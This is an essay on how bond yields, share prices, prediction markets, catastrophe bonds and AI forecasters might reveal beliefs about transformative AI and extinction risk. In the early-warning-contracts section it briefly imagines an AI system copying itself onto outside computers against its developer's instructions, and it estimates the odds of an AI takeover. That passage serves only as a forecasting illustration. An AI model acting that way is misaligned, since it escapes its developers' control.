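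In *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, Reuters columnist Dolan attributes part of the rise in yields to AI. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years, and argues that this spending, together with higher productivity, is raising the real interest rate at which the economy is in balance. Heavy borrowing to build data centers could raise rates even if AI later disappoints, so this effect is weak evidence about what investors expect AI to achieve.

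Central bank policy explains much of the rest. Richter traces the rise after 2021 to the Federal Reserve, which had held TIPS yields down by buying a large share of the bonds and then stopped. In November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days, which another Aktiencheck article, *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes to expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate. Even Basil Halperin, one of the three economists who made the original argument, was still discussing in March 2026 why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

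With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1 and no risk of death, a real rate of 3.19% corresponds to growth of about 2.2% a year. So investors clearly do not take explosive growth for granted. They could still see a sizeable chance of it. Let *q* be the chance that by 2056 everyone is dead, or that goods are so plentiful that nobody needs money. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end then loses a fraction *q* of its value, and its yield rises by about −ln(1 − *q*) / 30:

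| Chance of extinction or unlimited plenty by 2056 | Increase in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would add only 0.4 points to the yield. Expectations about the Federal Reserve moved the ten-year yield by 0.25 points in four days, so an effect of that size is hard to pick out. The low rates of early 2023 were good evidence that investors didn't regard transformative AI as nearly certain, but poor evidence against a 10% chance of extinction. The high rates of late 2026 don't establish such a chance either. Attributing the whole rise in the 30-year yield since 2021 to extinction or plenty would imply a probability of about two in three, which is absurd because the Federal Reserve explains so much of the rise.

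### Bond yields around new AI models

Economists can avoid some of this difficulty by looking at how yields change on news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi published a first version of such a study in 2025, covering model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell around the releases, which in a standard model means investors expected less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. The blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" to the question in the study's title, whether markets believe in transformative AI.

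The July 2026 version covers more model releases and reaches a different conclusion. Andrews and Farboodi now think investors do take the possibility seriously, because yields change at all around the release dates. They collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. More than half are in 2025.

On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a 20-year bond with a single payment at the end by about 2%. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release. News may have leaked, since outside testers sometimes get a model early. For example, the testing organization METR had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

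Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how Metaculus's forecast for "general" AI moved around each one. This is the question whose tests include assembling a model car. The median date moved earlier for 17 of the releases, which they take as a sign of faster progress than expected, and later for the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases but did not change significantly around the other 13.

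Many other things move bond yields, so the pattern could be a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi used three tests to see how likely that is:

- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often these produced changes as extreme as the real ones.
- **Shifted yields.** They kept the real dates but slid the record of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but it left out every release after 7 July 2025.
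- **Rank correlation.** They checked whether yields fell most around the releases where the Metaculus date moved earlier by the most.

The table gives the results as p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value of 0.04 means that a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no connection with yields. Researchers usually call anything below 0.05 statistically significant.

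| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| All, rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is good for the shorter period and mixed for the longer one, in which more unrelated news affects yields. No single release is responsible for the result. That needed checking because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out certain groups of two or three releases does make the result statistically insignificant, although its direction stays the same. The decline in long-term yields also remained when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market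 volatility and the tone of the news.

### What the fall in yields could mean

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the drop comes from the terms *δ* and *γg* in the formula above, except that *δ* is now the yearly chance of any outcome that makes money worthless, whether extinction or unlimited plenty. Real yields for periods more than ten years ahead fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other times. If risk aversion is 2 and growth explains the whole change, investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by:

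0.098 / 2 = 0.049 points

If extreme outcomes explain the whole market move, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of one by 0.098 percentage points. Changes in uncertainty seem to have contributed very little.

Both readings are hard to believe when the effects of the 30 releases are added up. Investors would have to expect growth to be 1.47 points a year lower than they did in late 2022, after three years of rapid progress in AI. Or they would have to think the yearly chance of an extreme outcome is 2.93 points lower. A probability can't fall below zero, so they would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or 59% over thirty years. Investors are very unlikely to have believed this around the time ChatGPT appeared and then stopped believing it as AI models improved. Andrews and Farboodi call the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

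They also have evidence that a changing chance of extinction cannot be the whole explanation. That chance cancels out of the ratio between the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS that pay on the same date, but the ratio also moved around the releases, at maturities of about nine years and longer.

Other economists have proposed reasons why good news about AI could lower yields even as investors become more optimistic about growth. For example, in Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages expect to be poorer, so they want more safe savings and accept a lower return on bonds. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

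A year earlier, the same economist had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), which assumes that households will control AI workers in proportion to their wealth when the technology arrives. In that model, expecting transformative AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. Investors who expect the same technology could therefore demand almost no interest or a great deal, depending on who they think will own it.

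A related explanation is that rich people save a larger share of what they have. Ricardo Caballero argues that if an AI boom makes them richer, they will invest more, partly in safe bonds, and push yields down. Yields could then fall even if nobody expects to become poorer.

A third possibility is that AI makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, starts from official US budget estimates. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government collects $572 billion less in tax, but its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the reverse effect and leaves more money to repay debt. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, about 4% of its market value, and lower yields by about 0.7 points. The yield figure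 is rough, and a note at the end of the article gives 1.01 points for the same case.

If Kung and Paron's explanation were the main reason for the decline, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found little movement in it. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened, because only the government would have become safer, but it didn't widen around the faster releases. The explanation may still account for part of the decline, since good news about AI could have made companies safer too and kept the gap from widening.

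None of these accounts explains why yields did not rise around the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases were not bad news. Metaculus also has a forecast of whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, which rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 around the faster ones. But the forecast stayed above 95% from autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first year.

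### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning people can use them only through their developer or its partners. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the study with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models.

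Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the average change was roughly zero.

Open and closed models use similar technology, so beliefs about what AI can do can't easily explain the difference. Investors may instead care about who profits. A closed model could enrich the shareholders of a few companies, who would save much of the money, while an open one could spread the gains and encourage thousands of firms to borrow for their own equipment. This would fit the explanations based on wealth and saving better than the one based on safer government debt, because faster growth should improve the government's finances whichever kind of model causes it.

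But in some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases was difficult to distinguish from the general trend. He also divided the models by performance, by distance from the best available model and, for open models, by whether a Chinese laboratory had made them. Each additional division makes it more likely that one will look important by chance. He found no meaningful difference between releases when the Metaculus date moved earlier and those when it moved later, although that difference was Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still declined around the faster releases, but the decline was less statistically significant.

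Investors probably react to new AI models, at least to closed ones, but it is unclear why. A lower yield could mean that they now expect less growth, a lower risk of extinction, a lower chance of abundance, or more growth that goes to the rich.

### Can shares be expensive because investors fear AI?

Chow and colleagues explain why share prices are even harder to interpret than bonds, even though the shares of AI companies depend directly on AI. Extinction would make the shares worthless, while a boom might make them valuable, so the two extremes push the price in opposite directions. A government might also seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, and the company that succeeds may not be on the stock market, as Anthropic wasn't until November 2026.

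Faster growth can even lower share prices. A share is worth its future dividends, but investors value those dividends less when interest rates are higher. If dividends grow at rate *g* forever and there is no uncertainty, the price is the next dividend divided by *r* − *g*. With impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 2:

- Growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 3%, so shares cost 1 / (0.03 − 0.01) = 50 times the dividend.
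- Growth of 3% gives an interest rate of 7%, so shares cost 1 / (0.07 − 0.03) = 25 times the dividend.

Fear can have the opposite effect and make AI shares expensive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes the same mechanism that led the programmer to pay 18 cents for a contract with a 10% chance of paying $1. In the paper's model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. It raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household with 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it had. At the paper's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75⁻⁴ ≈ 3.2 times as much to the household.

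Dividends from AI companies more than triple in the same event, while those from other companies grow by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay most when households most need the money, so households bid up their price as insurance. They can't insure themselves fully, because founders and early investors own much of the AI industry and don't sell their stakes on the stock market.

The table shows some of the resulting prices, as multiples of the yearly dividend:

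| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 0.8% | 5% | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In the first three rows, AI share prices rise as households become more afraid of losing their place in the economy, because the shares act as insurance against that loss. The risk of extinction counteracts this rise, since nobody can use the insurance after dying.

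AI agents wrote most of this paper, including the proofs. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and a set of tests, and wrote the preface and most of an appendix. In the preface, Chen admits that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written, because the agents failed to notice that the outline should have excluded extinction risk from that part. The proposition is about whether households would want to block AI development, so the mistake does not affect the prices above. A hand calculation using the paper's formula for other shares gives the 13.3 in the third row.

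The model shows that fear could make AI shares expensive, but it doesn't show that this has happened. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but ordinary optimism about profits would explain that just as well. Andrews and Farboodi also found no lasting pattern in the S&P 500 or Nvidia around the 30 releases. If investors used AI shares as insurance against rapid progress, one might expect Nvidia to have risen around the faster releases, unless traders had already allowed for the news.

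Even if Chen's model were exactly right, share prices would not show how likely investors think extinction is. In the fourth row of the table, the yearly chance of extinction is 0.8% × 5% = 0.04%. In the fifth it is 1.0% × 20% = 0.2%, five times as high, but each kind of share has almost the same price in both rows.

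## Can markets be redesigned to reach these questions?

A contract on an AI catastrophe attracts few traders, ties up their money for years and may pay out when nobody can spend the winnings. Bonds and shares are widely traded, but their prices reflect too much besides this risk. Economists, computer scientists and bloggers have proposed other designs that each avoid some of these problems.

### Subsidized markets

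On an ordinary exchange, a trader who has carefully researched an obscure question earns nothing from it unless somebody takes the other side of her bet. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, offers a way round this. A sponsor pays for an automatic dealer that always buys and sells, at a price that depends only on the contracts it has sold so far. If it has sold *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, and the sponsor has chosen a sum of money *b*, the dealer uses a cost formula and a price formula:

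*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

price of Yes = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. If *b* is $1,000 and nobody has traded yet, Yes costs 50 cents. Someone who buys 100 Yes contracts pays $51.25 and moves the price to 52.5 cents. With a larger *b*, the same purchase moves the price less, so the sponsor's choice of *b* sets the market's liquidity.

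Suppose a trader moves the price from *p* to *p*′ and holds her contracts until they settle. Her profit is:

- *b* ln(*p*′ / *p*) if the event happens
- *b* ln((1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)) if it does not

If one trader lowers the price from 50% to 30%, another lowers it from 30% to 10%, and the event does not happen, the sponsor pays them a total of *b* ln(0.7/0.5) + *b* ln(0.9/0.7). That equals *b* ln(0.9/0.5), which is what a single trader would earn for moving the price from 50% to 10%. The sponsor's cost therefore depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. In a market that starts at 50%, the sponsor pays the most if traders become certain of the right answer, which costs *b* ln(1/0.5) = *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*.

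This works well for events with probabilities near 50%, but the rewards are tiny for rare events. A trader who correctly lowers a price from 10% to 1% earns at most *b* ln(0.99/0.90), or 0.095*b*, and loses 2.3*b* if the event happens. The table shows how large *b* must be to give a trader an average profit of $1,000, which might pay for a few days of research.

| Correct change in price | Most she can earn | Average profit if the new price is right | *b* needed for $1,000 | Sponsor's largest possible loss, starting at 50% |
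|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.588*b* | 0.368*b* | $2,700 | $1,900 |
| 10% to 1% | 0.095*b* | 0.071*b* | $14,000 | $9,700 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 0.009*b* | 0.007*b* | $148,000 | $103,000 |

Much of the subsidy may also go to people who do no research. If the price of a rare event falls from 50% to 1% and the event does not happen, 86% of the sponsor's money goes to whoever moved the price from 50% to 10%, which anybody could have done. Hanson advises sponsors to start the market at their own estimate. Starting at 10% would avoid this waste, but the sponsor could then lose 2.3*b* if the event happened.

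A subsidy does not shorten the wait for payment. A trader who lowers the price from 10% to 1% pays 2.30*b* for No contracts that will return 2.40*b*, a gain of 4% over the whole life of the contract. A larger *b* lets the trader buy more contracts at the same prices, so the percentage gain stays the same. For a long contract, the sponsor would also have to pay interest on stakes, and contracts on extinction would still fail. A sponsor would probably get more for the money from contracts that settle within a year or two.

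### Early warning contracts

People who expect an AI catastrophe usually expect other things to happen first. An exchange could list contracts on those earlier events, which would settle while traders are still alive to collect.

Take an invented contract that pays $1 if independent investigators confirm by the end of 2028 that an AI system has copied itself onto outside computers against its developer's instructions. It trades at 15 cents. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually take control from humans. If that is where things are heading, she thinks the incident has a 60% chance of happening by 2028, and otherwise a 10% chance. Her overall estimate for the incident is:

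0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.15

She therefore agrees with the market price. If the incident happens, Bayes' rule gives her new estimate of the risk of a takeover:

(0.10 × 0.60) / 0.15 = 0.40, or 40%

Two other people agree with the price for different reasons. Ben thinks such incidents come from careless security and are equally likely whether or not AI is heading for a takeover. Carla sees the same link between incidents and takeover as Anna does, but she started with a much lower estimate of the risk.

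| | Risk of takeover now | Chance of incident if a takeover is coming | Chance of incident otherwise | Risk after an incident | Risk if there is none by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 4.7% |
| Ben | 10% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Carla | 1% | 60% | 14.5% | 4% | 0.5% |

None of them has a reason to trade with the others. If an incident happened, all three would see the same contract settle, but they would put the risk of a takeover at 40%, 10% and 4%. The market prices only the incident, so each reader has to judge how an incident affects the risk of a takeover.

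Adding more warnings requires more assumptions. Anna considers the first incident six times as likely if a takeover is coming. Suppose she considers a second incident three times as likely in that case, and both happen. Her odds rise from 1 to 9 to 18 to 9, which puts the risk at 67%. But this is right only if the second incident adds new evidence. If both happened at the same careless company, she should stay close to the 40% she reached after the first.

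A market can price some of these links. Hanson proves that, under his rule, a sponsor who has paid for markets on ten yes-or-no events can offer bets on all 1,024 combinations of them for no extra subsidy. Calculating the prices may be too hard for a computer, however. Traders could then bet on whether the second warning will happen if the first does. If the first has a 15% chance, and the second has a 40% chance if the first happens, the chance of both is 6%.

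The last step, from the warnings to the catastrophe, still has no usable price. This path adds 0.06 percentage points to the total risk if a reader assumes a 1% chance of extinction once both warnings have occurred, and 3 points if she assumes 50%. Early warning contracts also don't cover any catastrophe that comes without warning.

### Conditional contracts

Someone deciding on AI policy needs to know how much a law would reduce the risk more than they need to know how large the risk is. In 1999 Hanson suggested opening two markets on the same outcome. Bets in one count only if the government adopts the policy, and bets in the other count only if it does not. Bettors in the market that doesn't count get their money back. He later used the name "futarchy" for governing with such markets.

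Imagine contracts on whether an AI accident will kill at least 100 people by 2032, one for the case in which Congress passes a strict licensing law in 2027 and one for the case in which it does not. All the traders hold these beliefs, and they are correct:

| | If AI turns out to be dangerous (30% chance) | If AI turns out to be manageable (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the law | 80% | 10% |
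| Accident, with the law | 30% | 3% |
| Accident, without the law | 50% | 5% |

The law reduces the risk by two fifths in both columns. The price of the contract that assumes the law is the average over the cases in which Congress passes it:

(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.03) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24, or 24 cents

The same calculation for the contract that assumes no law gives 9 cents. A newspaper could report that the law would nearly triple the risk of a deadly accident. But if Congress decided regardless of the danger, the risk would be 11.1% with the law and 18.5% without it. The prices are misleading because Congress is much more likely to pass the law when AI is dangerous, so its passage is evidence of danger.

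*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an early version of the argument, used an election in which a foreign leader's survival in office affected both who would win and the risk of nuclear attack.

Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* shows that promising to do whatever the market favours can also fail to avoid the problem. In its example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet on heads for each coin, and the organizer flips only the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but bettors should pay more for B. If somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will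 fall and those who bet on it will get a refund. If B always lands heads, they will win for certain.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, reports that a blogger ran this as a real market and that people did bid B far above A. But he thinks the problem arises when the decision depends on information that appears after traders set the price. He would let people who have the decision-makers' information trade in the market, and announce the moment of decision just beforehand. In the licensing law example, this would work if traders already knew everything Congress would know when it voted. If they all knew that AI was dangerous, the prices would be 30 cents with the law and 50 cents without it, and the comparison would be correct.

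Hanson's remedy suits a company board that can decide at a set time better than a legislature that debates for months while information keeps coming out. Letting insiders trade would also bring back the conflicts of interest described earlier, since a senator's aide could bet on the law's effects while helping to write it.

A lottery would remove the bias completely. Congress could decide 5% of cases by coin flip, and bets would count only in those cases. The prices would then be 11.1 and 18.5 cents. But each contract would have only a 2.5% chance of counting, so a trader who found a 10-cent error would earn a quarter of a cent on average for correcting it. No legislature is likely to agree to this for a law about dangerous technology.

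Dynomight proves that changing the payouts does not help. He imagines two bettors who disagree only about what happens when the bets are cancelled. Any payment rule gives them the same expected winnings, so they will offer the same price even though they disagree about the coin. He still thinks people should run more conditional markets and treat them sceptically, as one piece of evidence, like a medical study without a control group.

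### Markets that settle on an opinion

The designs so far pay forecasters only after something happens. Another group pays them according to what other forecasters think, so they can be paid next week for a forecast about 2100.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market in which people state a probability one after another and can see all the earlier answers. After each answer there is a small chance that the market closes. The final answer then takes the place of the outcome. If the final probability is *r*, a person who changed the forecast from *p* to *p*′ receives:

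*b* × [*r* ln(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))]

This is Hanson's rule, except that payouts depend on an opinion instead of a fact. If *b* is $1,000, someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% earns $125 if the final answer is 30% and loses $77 if it is 5%.

A forecaster who believes the chance is 20%, and expects later forecasters to be honest, does best to answer 20%. They will know what she knows and more, but she cannot predict which way the extra information will move them, so on average she expects them to end at 20%. She might still be tempted to exaggerate, because later forecasters will treat her answer as evidence and she earns more if they end up confident. To prevent this, the market pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and uses the formula only for those who came well before the end. By the end, so much other information has come in that her exaggeration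 has little effect on the final answer.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that when everyone else is honest, honesty is the most profitable strategy. Their proof requires the following:

- Everybody is rational and cares only about average winnings.
- Everybody would hold the same belief if they had the same information, and they all know this.
- Different pieces of private information lead to different beliefs.
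- Each person's information is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed.
- Nobody's information is close to useless, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

The second condition describes the debate about AI risk poorly, since people read the same arguments and give probabilities from under 1% to over 90%. The fourth also fails, because forecasters rely on the same few papers and the same few companies' reports. If a paper's evidence triples the odds of a disaster, a forecaster who started at 1% should move to about 3%. But if ten forecasters have read that paper and each treats the others' answers as separate evidence, they will triple the odds ten times and finish at 99.8%. The market would then pay the people who raised the forecast, and no later event would correct the payments.

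Forecasters could also agree on a wrong answer in other ways. For example, they could all repeat the first number they see, but this is unattractive because nobody would improve on the previous answer, so nobody would earn anything. The design had not been tested with real people when it was published.

Karger and colleagues tested a related method, reciprocal scoring. In its basic form, an organizer divides skilled forecasters into two teams, and everyone tries to predict the other team's median answer. The main danger, according to Karger and colleagues, is that forecasters may agree on a poorly researched answer. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Whichever of these answers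 they expect from each other, none of them gains by giving a different one. But if they know that at least one of them always does the serious work, the others can win only by answering 500 million too.

In the first study, 1,284 online recruits made forecasts on ten questions. Those who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those whose rewards depended on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. In the second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the teams' medians were fairly similar.

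Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out a weakness in the first study. The superforecasters earned rewards for being right about the outcomes, so the participants were predicting people who had a reason to seek the truth. If two teams predicted only each other, neither would have that incentive. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and concluded that nobody should rely on them yet. In one experiment with a simpler method, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people who received a flat fee were more honest.

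Private information is another difficulty, and a serious one for AI. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read the article can safely use it. But suppose she has heard about an unpublished result at an AI company, and each person on the other team has only a 0.1% chance of hearing about it. The chance that they all miss it is about 95%, and she will score better by ignoring what she knows.

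Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about human extinction, since nobody can score the answers in the usual way. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some idea of what would follow, because it asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports their estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100:

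| | Fifth who best predicted others | Fifth who worst predicted others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The best predictors may have given lower figures because they understood their opponents' arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own estimate is near the middle of the group will then predict the group well without understanding anyone's arguments, and someone with an unusual view will predict it badly even if that view is correct.

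The same tournament shows how much harm a shared error could do under reciprocal scoring. A participant who gave AI a 40% chance of olympiad gold, when the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, would have lost points for being far from their forecast, and the olympiad result could not have changed her score.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up their money at the start and earn more than the safe rate of interest, but if a disaster meets the bond's terms, the insurer keeps the money. A bond on AI disasters would in effect be a No contract that pays interest. Sceptics would earn a good return while they waited, and the company or government that wanted the cover would bring money into the market.

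Suppose a one-year bond on a large AI disaster pays 10% when safe bonds pay 4%. In a normal year the investor earns 6 cents more per dollar than she would have earned safely. In a disaster she loses the $1.04 that a safe bond would have paid. If a dollar is worth *m* times as much to her after a disaster, she breaks even when the chance of a disaster, *q*, satisfies:

(1 − *q*) × 0.06 = *q* × *m* × 1.04

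The same 10% can then imply quite different risks:

| What the extra 6 points pay for | Implied chance of disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| Expected losses only | 5.5% |
| Expected losses, when a dollar is worth twice as much after the disaster | 2.8% |
| The same, after 2 points for holding a new kind of bond that is hard to sell | 1.9% |

Hurricanes rarely affect the world's share prices, so investors can hold hurricane bonds without worrying much about the rest of their savings. An AI disaster might hit AI companies, banks and power supplies at once, so investors would want a higher premium for covering it. They would also want more in case the insured company knows more about its own systems than they do, or takes less care once it has cover.

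Ordinary liability insurance for AI companies would reveal even less about the worst cases. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. The premium also depends on how much courts would order the company to pay. Neither kind of cover would put a price on the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

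A bond could still give a useful upper limit on the probability of smaller disasters. In the example, investors who believed the yearly risk was well above 5.5% would not buy the bond at 10%, unless they cared little about losing money. If several insurers sold such bonds with different triggers, comparing the premiums could show which kind of AI disaster worried investors most.

### AI forecasters

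An AI system doesn't need a financial stake to make a forecast, so it can answer questions on which nobody would trade. FutureSearch and Preseen sell AI forecasters that use added software to guide ordinary language models through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

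The agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that any of them is right. Systems built on similar models learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes, as forecasters do in a self-resolving market.

Contests on questions that settle within months provide better evidence. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Preseen's system also beat every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions. Alexander extended the trend in Metaculus's scores to July 2026 and added a bonus for the extra software. He estimated that the best systems would score about 31 points, compared with 36 for the top professional forecasters, and expected the systems to match the professionals about six months later.

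Trading results vary more. A founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, mostly by finding small errors in hundreds of markets faster than people could. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade with, and each lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi from January to March 2026. They lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for a shorter time. These models had little more than web search and a notebook, and newer ones have replaced them.

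Profits are also a poor measure of forecasting, because they depend on how much a trader bets and when. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) instead compare the Brier scores of forecasts and market prices. They calculate that reliably detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 settled questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. A single Metaculus Cup is therefore far too small to show whether an AI system is slightly better than the market. On current evidence, the best AI systems are close to the best humans on short questions, and they can produce in minutes a forecast that would take a human team weeks.

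AI forecasters avoid several of these problems. Their forecasts don't depend on a payout that could be delayed or lost to extinction, and no law prevents anyone from asking them about war or mass deaths. A user can also ask directly what effect a law would have, without the distortion in conditional contracts. For Anna, Ben and Carla, an AI forecaster could estimate the probability of a takeover after an incident, which no market prices.

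It would be harder to know whether to believe the answer. Alexander asked both systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and did not lose hope, because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had a good track record. He also noted that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on the future of AI before, but admitted that he had rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

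Neither side of that disagreement can cite a track record yet, because the systems are too new for any of their ten-year forecasts to have settled. Testing such forecasts by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's proposed standard would require recording about 350 of them now, on events that are not closely related, and comparing them with the outcomes in 2036.

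## Do bets make claims about AI risk more careful?

Robin Hanson's original case for betting, *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), was mostly about how scientists argue. Hanson complained that universities reward researchers more for telling a good story than for being right. He thought this did the most harm when a scientific question mattered for public policy, because journalists quote the scientists who exaggerate most and the public never hears what the other experts think. He wanted academics to back their claims with at least a small bet.

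One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1915 that continents drift. Other scientists called this impossible, but it became the accepted view after the 1960s. Hanson imagines Wegener offering to stake $1 against $4 on his theory, which makes sense for anyone who gives it more than a 20% chance. Scientists who thought the theory impossible could have taken the bet and expected to win the $1. If they all declined, they would have had trouble explaining why they still called it impossible.

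### A tax on loose talk

During the 2012 US election, the economist Alex Tabarrok made the best-known version of the argument that bets make claims more careful. Nate Silver's forecasting model gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning, while the television host Joe Scarborough called the race 50-50 and Silver a joke. Silver offered him a $1,000 bet, later raised to $2,000, with the money going to charity (The Week, *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*). The New York Times, which published Silver's blog, disapproved of the bet. Tabarrok replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012) that a bet costs more to people who don't mean what they say, so being willing to bet is a sign of honest belief.

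An even bet would have been a weak test of Silver's number, because anyone who gave Obama more than a 50% chance would have expected to gain from it. Tabarrok suggested a stricter test. If Silver believed his own odds of between three and four to one, he should have accepted either side of a bet at those odds, with a coin toss deciding which. His employer could even have bet part of his salary without telling him which side he was on, so that he had no reason to favour either candidate.

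Betting could make people more careful by penalizing those who are wrong, giving the public a price to check claims against, and giving good forecasters more influence than bad ones.

Tabarrok later added that betting makes claims more precise. Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) quotes the economist Adam Ozimek, who noticed that bloggers often convey an attitude toward a position without making a specific criticism of it. They can't do that in a bet, because both sides have to agree on what counts as losing.

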